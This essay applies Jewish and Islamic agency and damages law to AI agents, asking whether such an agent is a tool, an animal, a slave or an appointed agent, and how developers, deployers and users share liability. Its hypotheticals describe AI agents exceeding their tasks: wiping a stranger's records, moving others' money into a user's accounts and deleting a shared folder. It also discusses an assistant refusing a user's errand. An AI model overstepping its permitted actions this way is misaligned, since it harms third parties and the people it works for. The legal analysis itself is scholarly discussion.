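- The sender has no money. If agency works, the act belongs wholly to the sender and the victim has no claim on the agent. If it doesn't, the agent may have to pay after all. Falk and Heller disagreed about this.
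- A thief's agent slaughters the ox on the Sabbath, which is a separate sin. If the thief is liable through agency, the second wrong might cancel it. The lesson reads Maimonides' code as exempting the thief, though his commentary on the Mishnah seems to imply the reverse.

The child's case is the best evidence, and it favours causation. It also suggests that the rabbis could hold a sender responsible without any theory of agency.

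### Shammai and the hired killer

The majority held that if a man tells his agent to kill someone, the killer is liable and the sender is exempt. Shammai, a leading teacher of the late first century BCE, held the sender liable. He cited 2 Samuel 12:9, where the prophet Nathan tells King David, who had arranged for his soldier Uriah to die in battle, that he killed Uriah "with the sword of the children of Ammon".

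Later rabbis weren't sure how far Shammai meant to go. Sefaria has their three readings:

1. He thought there is agency for wrongdoing in general.
2. He meant only that the sender is liable before Heaven. This would imply that the majority exempted him even there, which the rabbis found hard to accept, so they concluded that both sides held him liable before Heaven and that Shammai thought the liability greater.
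3. He made an exception for killing alone, because of the verse about David.

Even on the first reading, the fourth-century rabbi Rava thought Shammai would exempt a man who sends someone to eat forbidden fat or to sleep with a forbidden relative. He said the Torah never makes one person liable for an act that another person enjoys.

The majority had to explain the verse about David, and took it to mean that he would not be punished for Uriah's death, just as he would not be punished for any other death by the Ammonite sword. They reasoned that Uriah had been disrespectful and so was a rebel. The explanation is strained, since Nathan says these words to condemn David.

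According to The Yeshiva World's *From the Daf*, Maimonides called a man who hires a killer a shedder of blood who deserves death at the hands of Heaven. The human court, however, can still punish only the killer.

### Ravina and Rav Sama

The rule that agents answer for their own wrongs assumes an agent who could have obeyed God instead. In Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b*, two Babylonian rabbis try to define such an agent precisely. They start with a thief who finds another man's animal in his own courtyard and shuts the gate on it. He has stolen the animal, though he never touched it. One theory was that a courtyard acquires things as its owner's agent, but that would make the courtyard an agent for theft.

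Ravina answered that the rule against agency for wrongdoing covers only an agent whom the law itself forbids to do the act. No law forbids a courtyard to steal, so its owner is liable. Rav Sama answered that the rule covers only an agent who can choose whether to do the errand, which excludes a courtyard because it cannot refuse what people put into it.

One objection to Ravina's test was that it could make a man liable for telling a slave or a married woman to steal, since they can't be made to pay. The reply was that the law does bind them, but they have no money yet.

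The two tests give different results when the agent is free to refuse but the act is forbidden only to the sender. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, but an ordinary Israelite may. If a priest sends an Israelite to betroth a divorced woman for him, Ravina holds the priest liable and Rav Sama does not. The other example is a man who asks a woman to round off the hair at a boy's temples, an act Leviticus 19:27 forbids only to men.

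| Who or what does the act | Ravina's test | Rav Sama's test |
|---|---|---|
| Courtyard where a stolen animal is shut in | Owner liable | Owner liable |
| Slave or married woman told to steal | Sender exempt | Sender exempt, if they could refuse |
| Israelite who betroths a divorced woman for a priest | Priest liable | Priest exempt |
| Woman who rounds a boy's hair for a man | Man liable | Man exempt |

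Rav Sama's condition might explain why Eliezer ben Nathan held an owner liable for ordering his slave to steal, because a slave whose owner can beat him is not very free to refuse. But the Talmud doesn't draw that conclusion, and Eliezer ben Nathan's stated concern was spite.

The law doesn't bind a child, so by Ravina's test his sender should be liable, yet the Mishnah exempts a man who sends a fire with a child. The Tosafists answered that a child can't be an agent at all, so neither test applies to him. Later Spanish commentators disagreed. According to y2jcpa, the *Nimukei Yosef* put a child in the same class as a courtyard, which would make the sender responsible for what the child does. The exemption for the man who sent the fire would then need another reason, such as Hezekiah's point that the man gave the child only a coal.

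Rav Sama's view was hard to apply to a messenger who doesn't know that he is doing wrong. Suppose a thief tells a man that he has an ox in a certain house and asks him to fetch it and look after it. The man leads the ox out and it dies. The thief is liable for taking it, although his messenger was an adult who could have refused the errand. The Tosafists explained that a messenger who doesn't know the ox is stolen is like the courtyard, because a person can't refuse a wrong he knows nothing about. Greene (2024) describes a similar case in which someone unwittingly accepts a stolen animal as payment.

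The Tosafists' answer improves Rav Sama's test, because an agent now counts as free to refuse only if he knows what he would be refusing. Ravina's test is harder to adapt. The law against theft binds the deceived messenger, who is an adult Jew, so by the test's wording he, not the thief, should be liable for the ox. Rabbi Daniel Nevins applied both tests to the question of whether a machine can refuse an order, in a 2019 passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025).

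### Agents who depart from their instructions

An agent who breaks his instructions generally loses his authority. If a husband tells an agent to divorce his wife only in the house and the agent does it in the attic, or to use only his right hand and the agent uses his left, she is not divorced. The rabbis applied the rule even to trivial conditions because only the husband had the power to divorce her, and he could delegate it on any terms.

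Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish disagreed about whether an agent had to carry out his instructions in the order given. In the case they discussed, a husband tells his agent to collect an article from his wife and then give her the bill of divorce, but the agent gives her the bill of divorce first. Rabbi Yohanan held the divorce invalid. Resh Lakish held it valid, presumably because he thought the husband cared about getting the article back and not about the order.

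Where the instructions leave room for judgment, the agent is allowed some error. A farmer who tells his agent to set aside the priest's share without naming an amount probably has the usual fiftieth in mind. If the agent gives a fortieth or a sixtieth instead, the gift stands. On a crop of 1,200 measures, the farmer would expect to give 24 and must accept anything from 20 to 30. The Mishnah adds that if the agent deliberately gave more than the farmer wished, the gift is void.

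The rule is stricter for agents who make bargains. When brothers divide the goods they inherit, Rav Nahman treated them like buyers and sellers. An error of less than a sixth stands, an error of exactly a sixth must be repaid, and a larger one cancels the division. Rava added that a brother who sent an agent need not accept even the small error, because he can object that he sent the agent to help him, not to harm him.

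Suppose each brother's fair share is 600, and one of them divides the goods in person and comes away with 550. He has lost a twelfth and cannot reopen the division, though he could if his agent had made the same mistake. The distinction makes sense from his side, since a man accepts the risk of small errors when he bargains for himself but does not authorise an agent to make them for him. It is less fair to his brother, who dealt honestly and may have to give back 50 because he was dealing with an agent.

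The rabbis valued certainty when a court was involved. When a court-appointed steward divided an estate for orphans, Shmuel let them object once they grew up, but Rav Nahman said they could not, since otherwise "what advantage is there to the power of the court"? A steward may also accept a temporary loss for the orphans if it will benefit them in the end.

If a husband tells his agent "deliver this bill", the agent can send someone else, at least if he falls ill. If the husband says "*you* deliver it", most opinions don't allow a substitute, though one reading makes an exception for illness. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel didn't allow one with either wording. If the husband has also told the agent to collect an article, the agent may not send a substitute, because the husband presumably doesn't want a stranger holding his property.

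Rav Ashi thought that if the first agent dies, the authority of every agent after him ends. His son Mar dismissed this as something his father had said in his youth. Mar said that all the agents act on the husband's authority, so only the husband's death matters. Article 1466 of the Mejelle has the same rule. An agent may appoint another only if the principal permits it, and the second is then the principal's own agent and keeps his authority if the first dies.

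### The Islamic agent as trustee

The Mejelle's book on agency, in the translation on IIUM's website, requires an agent to be of sound mind and to understand what he is doing, but not to be an adult. A child who understands buying and selling may act as an agent, though the rights under the contract belong to his principal. Jewish law would not accept such a child as an agent, perhaps because the rabbis were thinking first of marriage and divorce, while the Ottoman commission that drafted the Mejelle was thinking first of trade.

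An agent holds his principal's goods as a trustee, as if they had been left with him for safekeeping. Under Article 1463, he owes nothing if they perish without his fault or negligence. Jurists distinguished *transgression*, exceeding what he was allowed to do, from *neglect*, failing to take due care. If thieves rob a careful agent of 1,000 piastres, the principal bears the loss.

A messenger has the same protection, so the loss falls on whoever sent him. Suppose a debtor sends 1,000 piastres to his creditor and the money disappears on the way. If the messenger was the debtor's, the debtor must pay again. If the messenger was the creditor's, the debt is settled and the creditor has lost the money.

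An agent who departs from his instructions when buying usually ends up owning what he bought. The code gives many examples:

| Instruction | What the agent did | Who owns the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a certain house for 10,000 piastres | Paid more | Agent |
| The same | Paid less | Principal |
| Buy on credit | Paid cash | Agent |
| Buy for cash | Bought on credit | Principal |
| Buy a ram | Bought a sheep | Agent |
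| Buy cloth for a cloak | Bought too little to make one | Agent |

The principal may keep the benefit of a departure that helps him, such as a lower price, but he needn't accept a different kind of thing, however good the bargain. A judge must also interpret the instruction according to who gave it. If a man who hires out horses asks for "a horse" and his agent pays 20,000 piastres for an Arabian, the horse belongs to the agent.

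In the house example, unlike under Rava's rule, the seller keeps his sale and his price, and the agent who made the mistake has to pay that price. An agent who sells can't take over the bargain in this way. If he sells below the price the principal fixed, the sale needs the principal's approval. If he has already handed the goods over, the principal can make him pay the difference, so an agent who sells a 1,000-piastre watch for 800 owes 200.

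### Craftsmen and the public

If everyone who holds another person's property is a trustee, a dyer who loses a customer's cloth owes nothing unless the customer can prove negligence, which customers rarely can, since they weren't in the workshop. Muslim jurists reported that Ali, the fourth caliph, made dyers and goldsmiths liable for goods customers left with them and said nothing else would set people right, but al-Shafi'i doubted the report.

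Al-Shatibi, a jurist in Granada who died in 1388, argued that holding craftsmen liable for goods lost in their care served the public good. People need craftsmen and can't watch them work. If craftsmen never had to pay, some would be careless and others would steal the goods and claim to have lost them. If people stopped using craftsmen, everyone would suffer. An honest dyer may sometimes pay for a loss that was not his fault, but al-Shatibi thought this a smaller harm than leaving the public unprotected.

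In the Mejelle's book on hire, an employee who works for one employer is a trustee (Article 610). An employee who serves the public, such as a tailor or porter, must pay for damage his own work causes, even if he was careful (Article 611).

The schools differed on losses that the craftsman's work did not cause. Abu Hanifa treated the cloth as held on trust, so a dyer owed its value if he ruined it in the vat but nothing if a thief took it. Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani made him pay for theft as well, and excused him only for disasters he could not have prevented, such as a great fire. The Malikis made him pay unless he could prove that the cloth was lost through no fault of his own, which in effect moved the burden of proof to the only person who had the evidence.

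### Orders and compulsion

For orders to do harm, the *Mejelle*, the Ottoman civil code, reached nearly the same result as the rabbis. Under Article 89, the person who commits an act is responsible for it, not the person who ordered it, unless the one who gave the order compelled him. If I tell you to slaughter my neighbour's sheep and you do, you pay for it.

The reasoning differs, though, because the rabbis asked whom the agent should have obeyed and the Hanafis asked whether the order had any legal force. Article 95 makes any order to deal with someone else's property void, so the agent cannot use it as an excuse and the victim has no claim on the person who gave it. Article 35 also forbids giving such an order, but does not require the person who gives it to pay.

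Hanafi jurists also dealt with the deceived agent. If I tell you to slaughter someone else's sheep, you have to pay its owner, but you can recover the money from me only if you believed the sheep was mine. In such cases, the Tosafists made the thief liable and compared his unwitting messenger to a courtyard. The Hanafi rule lets the victim sue the agent at once and still puts the loss on the deceiver, if he can pay.

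The exception for compulsion depends on how severe the threat was. Article 949 separates *major* constraint, a threat of death or the loss of a limb, from *minor* constraint, such as a threat of a beating or prison. Under Article 1007, if someone destroys property because of a major threat, the person who made the threat pays. If the threat was minor, the person who destroyed the property pays.

Killing was much more controversial. All the jurists agreed that a man who is told to kill or die must refuse, because his life is worth no more than the victim's. They disagreed about whom to execute if he gives in. In the *Hidaya*, al-Marghinani reports four answers:

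| Jurist | The man who made the threat | The man who killed |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Hanifa and al-Shaybani | Faces execution | Does not |
| Zufar, another pupil of Abu Hanifa | Does not | Faces execution |
| Abu Yusuf | Does not, but owes blood money | Does not |
| Al-Shafi'i | Faces execution | Faces execution |

Zufar applied the rule that the direct doer answers for the act. Abu Hanifa thought that fear for his life makes a man a tool in someone else's hand, at least for punishment, although he still sins. Abu Yusuf thought each man was partly responsible, so there was too much doubt to execute either. Al-Shafi'i concluded from much the same facts that both could be executed, and the Malikis and Hanbalis agreed.

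Abu Hanifa's argument is weakest where he compares the man to a sword, because the man could have refused, and all sides agreed that he should have. Al-Shafi'i's answer avoids that difficulty but makes no allowance for the man's terror.

Jewish law also requires a man to die rather than kill. When someone told Rava that the lord of his town had threatened to kill him unless he killed another man, Rava answered that he should let himself be killed, and asked who could say that his blood was redder than the other man's. But Maimonides ruled that a court does not execute a man who gives in to such a threat, because he acted under compulsion.

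## Whether an AI agent is more like a tool, an animal, a slave or an appointed agent

Jurists who write about AI usually start by asking which old category it belongs to, because each category has its own rule for payment. Suppose a firm sets an AI agent to tidy the firm's files, but the agent also gets into a stranger's computer and wipes records that cost 1,000 to replace. Nobody told it to do that, it has never done so before, and the firm could sell its rights in the agent for 50.

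| If the agent counts as | The rule | The firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| A tool in the firm's hand | People pay in full for what they do themselves | 1,000 |
| A pit, in Jewish law | The digger does not pay for utensils | 0 |
| A fire, in Jewish law | The person who lit it does not pay for hidden goods | 0 |
| An ox, in Jewish law | Half the loss, up to the value of the ox, until it is forewarned | 50 |
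| An animal, in Islamic law | Nothing, unless someone was directing it or failed to restrain it | 0, or 1,000 if the firm counts as its driver |
| A slave, in Jewish law | The owner is exempt | 0 |
| A slave, in Islamic law | The owner may surrender him | 50 |
| An appointed agent, in either | The agent answers for his own wrong | 0 |

The firm clearly has to pay for the whole loss only if the AI agent is treated as a tool, or as an ox whose owner had already been warned that it was dangerous. Under most of the other rules, the stranger who was harmed gets little or nothing.

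### A tool

*Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) is an early Jewish ruling that AI functions like a tool. The law committee of Conservative Judaism, a large American denomination, approved it by 18 votes to none. Ravina and Rav Sama had set tests for when an agent bears his own blame, and Nevins found that a machine meets neither, because no law binds it and it has no free will. He thought it would be as absurd to whip a driverless car for murder as to punish a courtyard for stealing a goat. Liability therefore stays with the person who gave the machine its task.

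In December 2025 Farhan, a mufti in the Jordanian department that issues religious rulings, reached much the same result from the law of direct doers and causers. If a self-driving car kills someone, the car is the direct doer, who would normally be liable. Farhan compares the car to a whale that swallows a man someone threw into the sea. Neither the whale nor the car has legal capacity, so the human behind it is liable, and for the car he says this is the operator or the programmer. He also cites a paper by Najlaa Ibrahim, an Egyptian professor of comparative Islamic law, who treats a robot under someone's control as a knife in a killer's hand and thinks the controller could even face retaliation.

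A writer in Public Discourse, an online journal, argues that whatever cannot bear an obligation cannot take the blame either, so the blame stays with whoever sent it out. The writer draws on Jewish sources about the golem, a figure that a rabbi makes out of dust and brings to life by mystical means. In the Talmud, Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, ruled that a golem could not be one of the ten men needed for public prayer.

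Rava's golem failed because it could not speak, but chatbots speak fluently. One reply is that their speech is superficial because no Creator gave them a soul, but that will persuade only readers who already share the theology.

The more serious difficulty is that ordinary tools don't choose what to do. Farhan admits that an AI system is not a mere tool in the usual sense, because it can make certain decisions. Nevins admits this too when he considers whether work that a machine does for someone on the Sabbath counts as that person's own. He writes that autonomous machines "are not mere tools in the hand of a person", since they gather information that the user did not supply or even anticipate.

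Both men can answer that "tool" describes the machine's legal standing and not its behaviour, since a machine cannot owe money or be punished however cleverly it acts. This is a good answer, but a machine's lack of legal standing does not by itself make its user liable. A whale has no legal standing either, and nobody pays if it swallows a swimmer whom nobody threw in. Someone who throws a person to a whale is liable because he did something wrong, whereas a firm that sets an AI agent to lawful work has not done a comparable wrong. Farhan also cites the saying about the dumb beast, which would leave the loss with the victim. For compensation in such cases he relies on Jordan's civil code, which makes whoever does harm pay even if he lacks discernment.

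Calling an AI agent a tool also doesn't settle who is wielding it. Nevins considers the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor and the user. He argues that the wielder should be whoever is most responsible for the particular action, and that the law needs a way to hold several people liable together.

The Jewish Vues column on AI and Bava Kamma compares AI to a gun. The manufacturer may have to pay if a gun malfunctions, but if someone shoots a person with it, the shooter pays. The column has no byline, but its author is probably Gil Student, a rabbi at the Orthodox Union whom Rabbinical Alliance (2026) introduces as a columnist for the paper. The comparison works for someone who uses AI to commit fraud. It is less useful for the wiped records, because nobody aimed the agent at the stranger and it may have been working exactly as designed.

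### Property that moves by itself

Most of the earlier Jewish opinions were about self-driving cars. They started from the ordinary driver, who does damage with his own body. Rabbi Yosef Zvi Rimon, head of a rabbinic programme at the Jerusalem College of Technology, explained this in *The Next Frontier in Jewish Law* (*Jewish Action*, spring 2020). He took a ruling by the medieval authority Asher ben Yehiel, known as the Rosh, to mean that a driver at the wheel is like a man holding a sword. The Hazon Ish, who died in 1953, went further and held people liable for cars and motorised ploughs they had set going, even after they took their hands off the controls.

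Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka argued in 2018, in the Israeli journal *Tehumin*, that a self-driving car is different, because it acts independently and in ways its user could not anticipate. Nevins summarises their main comparisons:

- **Plough and donkey.** Nahmanides explained why a man who ploughs with an animal on the Sabbath is fully liable for the work, while a man who loads a moving donkey is not. The yoked animal is like a tool in a craftsman's hand, but the donkey walks of its own accord, only somewhat mindful of its driver.
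- **Second force.** If a man ties someone up and releases water directly onto him, he has killed him as if with an arrow. If the water reaches the victim less directly, the force that kills him is no longer the man's own. The harm a car does on its way to an address its user requested could also count as a second force.
- **Permitted risk.** Two people who collide while running in a park both had a right to run there and knew that it could happen. As self-driving cars become common, people on the roads will likewise accept some risk from them.
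- **Indirect damage.** For a court to award payment as garmi, the damage must generally be direct, immediate and certain, and damage by a self-driving car is none of these.

Sprung and Malka concluded that users should not pay for freak accidents or failures they could not have anticipated. When they wrote, cars that needed no human supervision were still in the future, so almost any failure might have seemed unforeseeable. That excuse weakens as accidents accumulate and their causes become known.

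Their comparisons show that the accident is not the passenger's own act, but don't settle whether the owner should pay. A driver doesn't break the Sabbath when his donkey walks of its own accord, but the donkey's owner still pays if it eats a neighbour's crop. Nevins thought the owner of a self-driving car might still owe part of the loss, and he criticised Sprung and Malka for not asking whether a machine could count as harmless or forewarned.

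Rimon did focus on the owner's responsibility. Asked about a self-driving vehicle that had killed someone, he classed the car as property that does damage. An owner might object that somebody else programmed the car, and Rimon suggested replying that the owner was obliged to make sure the programmer's work was up to standard. But a buyer can't inspect millions of lines of code, so this duty is either impossible to meet or amounts to buying from a reputable firm and installing the updates.

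Rimon saw that liability for a self-driving car depends on the old dispute about why owners pay for damage their property does. If they pay because the property is theirs, even a careful owner must pay unless he can prove that the accident was beyond his control. If they pay for failing to guard it, he must pay only if he is found negligent.

Rabbi David Ohayon argued that liability for damage by a self-driving car depends on whether someone must supervise it, in an undated answer on Meshiv, a website where rabbis reply to readers' questions. He used the engineers' scale of automation, which runs up to level 5. At level 3 the owner must still supervise the car. If he doesn't and it does damage, he must pay, like a man who lights a fire and fails to watch it, because a moving car is dangerous like a fire. At levels 4 and 5 nobody has to supervise, and the owner and operator are exempt. In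 his view, they have at most caused damage indirectly and unintentionally, for which a person is not liable even before Heaven.

This creates an odd incentive, because an owner can escape liability by buying a car that needs less supervision. If a moving car is like a fire, it is hard to see why a level 4 car would be different. Ohayon could answer that a person is responsible only for what he is bound to guard, and that a passenger with no controls can't guard anything. But he doesn't name anyone who takes over the duty. He leaves that to civil law, noting that, according to some opinions, people who know the state's rules and put a car on the road have accepted the state's rules on payment.

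The *Jewish Vues* columnist compared AI that exists only as software to a pit and a fire. Code sitting on a computer is stationary like a pit, but it may be able to travel between computers like a fire. He cites a book by Shaul Moshe Alter on someone who deliberately releases a computer virus. Alter gives two possible reasons for making that person pay. The virus may count as a fire, since it does harm elsewhere, or as a movable pit, following a ruling by the twentieth-century Jerusalem authority Shlomo Zalman Auerbach.

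Classifying AI as a pit or a fire would have strange results. If AI is a pit and it crashes a car, nobody pays for the damage to the car, because the digger of a pit doesn't pay for utensils. If it is a fire, nobody pays for corrupted financial records, which the columnist thinks may count as hidden goods. The second conclusion is doubtful, because Maimonides did not extend the exemption for hidden goods to the contents of a house, and keeping records on a computer is as normal as keeping belongings at home.

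### An animal

After calling AI a tool, Nevins added that it might be more like an animal, whose owner is responsible "to a greater or lesser extent depending on typical performance". He had made a similar point about expectations a few months earlier, in a commentary on the Exodus laws (Nevins 2019, *From Mishpatim to MobileEye*).

The *Jewish Vues* columnist gives the example of a man who asks an AI agent to check his bank balances and move money between his accounts. Without being asked, the agent also looks into other people's accounts and moves their money into his. Unlike a tool, an animal might do something like this.

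The Jewish Vues column on golems rejects comparing chatbots such as ChatGPT to animals. It relies on the contemporary American rabbi J. David Bleich, who found that the authorities variously classed the golem as a Jew, a non-Jewish person, an animal or an inanimate object. The columnist thinks a chatbot must be an inanimate object because it has no body, doesn't move and is not alive.

Having a body matters in the law of prayer and marriage, but it is a poor test of liability for damage. The rabbis made people pay for damage done by their fires, and fire isn't alive, so someone could have a duty to guard an AI agent even if it isn't an animal. It is harder to decide which of the exemptions for oxen, pits and fires its owner could claim.

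The ox rules have a more practical drawback. The owner of a harmless animal pays half the damage, but never more than the animal is worth. A herder's ox might be worth as much as the ox it killed, but a copy of a program may be worth almost nothing, so the cap would nearly eliminate the payment.

Nevins noticed another problem. Because half damages are a fine, the owner of a self-driving car who reports an accident to the authorities might owe nothing. Applied to firms, this rule would reward those that admit to incidents, but at the victims' expense.

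The best defence of the comparison is that the half payment applied only to harm from unusual behaviour. An ox counts as forewarned from the start for what oxen normally do, so its owner pays in full for that harm. Once a type of failure becomes common among AI agents, a court could treat it as natural to them and make the owner pay the whole loss, even if his own agent had never failed that way before.

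Under the Islamic rules, much depends on whether somebody was in charge of the animal, and it is hard to say when somebody is in charge of an AI agent. A user who approves each step is very like a man holding the reins, while one who types a single instruction in the morning and reads the results in the evening is more like a herder who has let his flock out to graze.

The comparison with animals fits the buyers of AI agents better than their makers. An animal's owner is excused partly because nobody chose the animal's nature, but someone chose how to train the AI model and what the agent could access. A shopkeeper who buys an agent from a large company, though, has no more say in its training than a herder has in a camel's appetite.

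### A slave

The rabbis excused owners for harm done by their slaves partly because slaves, unlike animals, understand what they are doing. The columnist in Jewish Vues suggests that AI may resemble a slave in this way. He relies on Joshua Falk's explanation that "ox" covers animals and not people because people have intelligence. If a slave differs from an ox because he can choose which damage to do, an AI agent may have that ability too.

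What the owner then owes depends on whether the exemption comes from the rabbis or the Torah. Meir Auerbach and the Hazon Ish differed on this, though neither was considering machines. If the rabbis created it, as Auerbach held, the columnist assumes that it does not cover AI, and the firm in the example would owe 1,000 for the wiped records. If it comes from the Torah, as the Hazon Ish held, the firm would owe nothing.

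The Hazon Ish's argument may not apply to AI agents. He reasoned that "ox" does not include human beings, and an AI agent is not a human being. His argument would exempt an AI agent's owner only if slaves were excluded from the category because of their intelligence, as Falk thought, and not because they were human. A follower of the Hazon Ish could therefore exempt the owners of slaves and still hold the owners of AI agents liable.

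The rabbis' exemption for owners also left the slave himself owing the debt. An AI agent cannot be freed and will never earn money of its own, so exempting its owner would cancel the debt.

The Islamic rule of surrender does little to support the comparison, because surrendering a program would do little for the victim. The owner could keep a copy, and the victim might receive the same program that wiped his records.

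### The moral objection to the slave comparison

Many people object to comparing AI agents with slaves before they consider the rules on compensation. One objection is that enslaved people were human beings whom the law treated as property, and comparing them with software repeats the insult. The comparison may also make slavery look like an ingenious system of liability.

Another objection concerns the machines themselves. In October 2026 ynet interviewed Mois Navon, a rabbi who used to hold a senior post at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems (*אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had privately invited religious figures from around the world to discuss how to treat the model. Navon told the company's founders that if they believe Claude is human, they are in effect employing slaves. His point is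 conditional, since according to the interview's headline he thinks AI is only a machine and is not alive.

Nevins faced the first objection when he reached the Talmud's discussion of a man who tells his wife or his slave to steal. He acknowledged that it is offensive to pair women with slaves, and to permit slavery at all, and noted that forms of slavery persist today, including in democracies. He continued with the passage because it dealt with what such a hierarchy meant for agency, not whether the hierarchy was just.

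That is a sound reason for studying the rules. Someone can learn that surrender limited an owner's loss to the price of the slave without thinking anybody should have owned him. It is a weaker reason for adopting the rules, because some, including surrender, worked only by making the slave worse off.

A lawmaker can cap a firm's liability, or make it set money aside for claims, without mentioning slaves, and will probably explain the rule better that way. Navon's condition makes the comparison even harder to use, because the more an AI agent is like a person who understands and can suffer, the better the slave rules fit it but the less anyone should be allowed to own it.

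### An appointed agent

The phrase "AI agent" suggests the law of agency, and a firm could gain a good deal from taking it literally. The agent's purchases and contracts would count as the firm's own, but the firm would not be liable for the agent's wrongs. A stranger whose records the agent wiped would have to sue the program instead.

Jewish law doesn't allow an AI to be an appointed agent, since an agent must be an adult of sound mind whom the relevant law binds. But something that isn't an agent can carry out part of an errand. Nevins cites a Talmudic case about leaving food at a certain place to extend the distance a person may walk on the Sabbath. If a man sends the food with an elephant or a monkey, the extension isn't valid unless he has told another person to receive it from the animal. Later authorities used the phrase "act of a monkey" to justify sending a bill of divorce by post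 to an agent at the other end. A responsible person must send the item and another must receive it, while whatever carries it between them only transports it.

Evan der Millner develops a similar idea in Universitas Scholarium's *The Long Hand*. He is the rector of an online project that offers advice from AI simulations of scholars. His example is an AI agent that reads an opinion in a team's chat channel, decides that a proposed code change is sound and merges it, which breaks the company's live system. An appointed agent needs *da'at*, the understanding to grasp what the sender wants and adapt to circumstances. Der Millner argues that AI lacks *da'at* and is more like a courtyard that acquires things for its owner, which some rabbis treated as an extension of the owner's hand. On his view, an AI agent's acts count as its owner's.

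American law reaches the same result. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of that law, a computer program cannot be an agent and is treated as an instrument of its user, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court also reached that result without any theory of agency, by treating Google's AI search summaries as an expression of the company's own business.

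One objection to comparing an AI agent to a hand is that a hand doesn't judge whether code is sound. Der Millner replies that the test is whether the system can refuse a wrongful order in a way the law can recognise as a moral choice, not whether it follows learned patterns, which a human messenger also does.

Der Millner holds that the less a user supervises an agent, the more completely its acts are his own, because there is nobody else for them to belong to. Ohayon's rule for car owners is the reverse, and exempts someone who no longer has to supervise. They may differ because they had different cases in mind. A passenger in a fully automatic car has no useful way to intervene, and regulators have allowed him not to try, whereas an office worker who lets an AI agent merge code without review has chosen not to look and could start reviewing at any time.

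### Whether an AI agent can refuse an order

Nevins based his ruling partly on the fact that machines in 2019 could not refuse orders within the range of tasks their makers had set. The editors of Scribe Quarterly, who reprinted the passage, warned that six years is a very long time in AI. Chatbots and AI agents now decline many requests, and often give a rule or a risk as the reason.

Nevins imagined an AI assistant that has noticed its user is an alcoholic and declines to take him to a liquor store unless a relative, a doctor or a parole officer is consulted. He thought such systems might eventually qualify as full moral agents, and asked whether they would then be responsible for their own conduct.

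This is a problem for any test of liability that relies only on the agent's ability to refuse. According to the Public Discourse article, a sender escapes liability if his fire passed through an intermediary who could have refused. Rav Sama's test, whether the agent can choose to do the errand, has the same weakness. A firm could point to the many requests its AI agent turns down, argue that the agent was also free to turn down the one that led to harm, and pay nothing.

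One reply is that these are not real refusals. Universitas Scholarium takes this view, since der Millner thinks a model's refusal cannot yet be read as a moral judgement. Nevins similarly wrote that machines have no experience of obligation or guilt. This may be right, but it is hard to prove, and courts would have to decide what goes on inside a machine. The view will also get harder to defend if refusals become more consistent and better reasoned.

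A better reply is that refusal without legal standing shifts nothing. The argument has three steps:

1. When a human agent does wrong, the law has two reasons to look to him and not to the sender. He could have refused, and he can be made to answer for what he did.
2. The power to refuse explains why it is fair to blame him. It doesn't create anyone who can pay.
3. An AI agent has no property, no duties that a court will enforce and no future in which it might pay. Even if it could have refused, there is nobody to whom the debt can move, so it stays with the people who made or used the agent.

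The Talmud supports this, since even a slave or a married woman told to steal was liable for the theft before having any money to pay. Nevins reads the passage as requiring both the ability to refuse the errand and the ability to pay for the wrong. He found the same distinction in an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, which exempts an owner who hands his sheep to a son, an agent or a slave, but not one who hands them to a minor.

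The child sent with a fire is the hardest case for the argument, because the child has no legal standing and yet his sender is not liable in court. But on Hezekiah's explanation, the sender is exempt only if he gave the child a glowing coal rather than an open flame. The exemption therefore depends on how dangerous the thing was when the sender handed it over, not on whether the child could have refused. A firm that gives an AI agent its passwords and internet access is handing over something closer to a flame.

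Someone could also challenge the assumption that no law binds an AI agent. Student (2025) tentatively suggested that one can argue that a golem and an AI are theologically bound by the natural laws that reason can discover. If so, an AI agent might pass Ravina's test, since he asked only whether the law forbids the agent to do the act. But a theological duty doesn't compensate a victim. The slave's duty mattered to his victim because the slave might one day be able to pay.

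A refusal can still change which human being pays. Der Millner proposes that AI agents work under an explicit set of norms, that the system log each refusal with the norm it cites, and that anyone who overrides a refusal have to acknowledge doing so. He doesn't think this makes the machine an agent, but it does show who made the decision and at what point. If a firm's AI agent declines to enter a stranger's computer and an employee orders it to carry on, the firm can hardly claim that the damage was a surprise, much like the owner whose neighbours told him to tie up his bull.

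The absence of a refusal proves much less. The messenger in the Tosafists' case raised no objection to fetching the ox because he didn't know it was stolen.

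## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users of AI agents

A bookkeeping company sells software with an AI agent that runs on a model another firm trained. A customer asks the agent to free up space in his online storage. The agent deletes everything in a folder of drawings that an architect he has never met had shared with him by mistake. She has no backup, and redoing the drawings costs her 100,000.

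The firm that trained the model is the developer, the bookkeeping company is the deployer and the customer is the user. The deployer let the agent delete files without confirmation. The deployer could sell its rights in the agent for 5,000.

No premodern jurist considered such a case, so applying the old rules to it means extrapolating. Four extrapolations affect every result below:

- The agent counts as property that can do damage, as an ox does.
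- Deleted drawings count as damaged property. The closest precedent is the creditor's burned bond, which Maimonides valued at the debt and not at the price of the paper.
- The developer counts as the owner of the ox and the deployer as someone renting it. A court could equally call the deployer the owner, since it built the agent. The developer would then drop out, because no rule charges whoever bred an ox.
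- The agent is worth what the deployer's rights in it would sell for.

### Who pays as the facts change

The last column gives the further extrapolation that each row needs.

| Facts | Jewish rules on animals and keepers | Mejelle's rules on animals | Further extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incident, out of character for the agent | Deployer pays 5,000 | Nobody pays | The deletion is like a goring |
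| First incident, an ordinary slip | Deployer pays 100,000 | Nobody pays | The deletion is like trampling, and the folder is like the architect's field |
| The deployer knew the agent did this | Deployer pays 100,000 | Deployer pays 100,000 | Complaints count as testimony or as a neighbour's warning |
| Only the developer knew | Developer pays 100,000 | Developer pays 100,000 if someone had warned it | The rule for a borrowed ox covers a rented one |
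| The user told the agent to delete her folder | Deployer pays 5,000, and the user is liable before Heaven | User pays 100,000 | The instruction is like setting a dog on someone, or driving sheep into a field |
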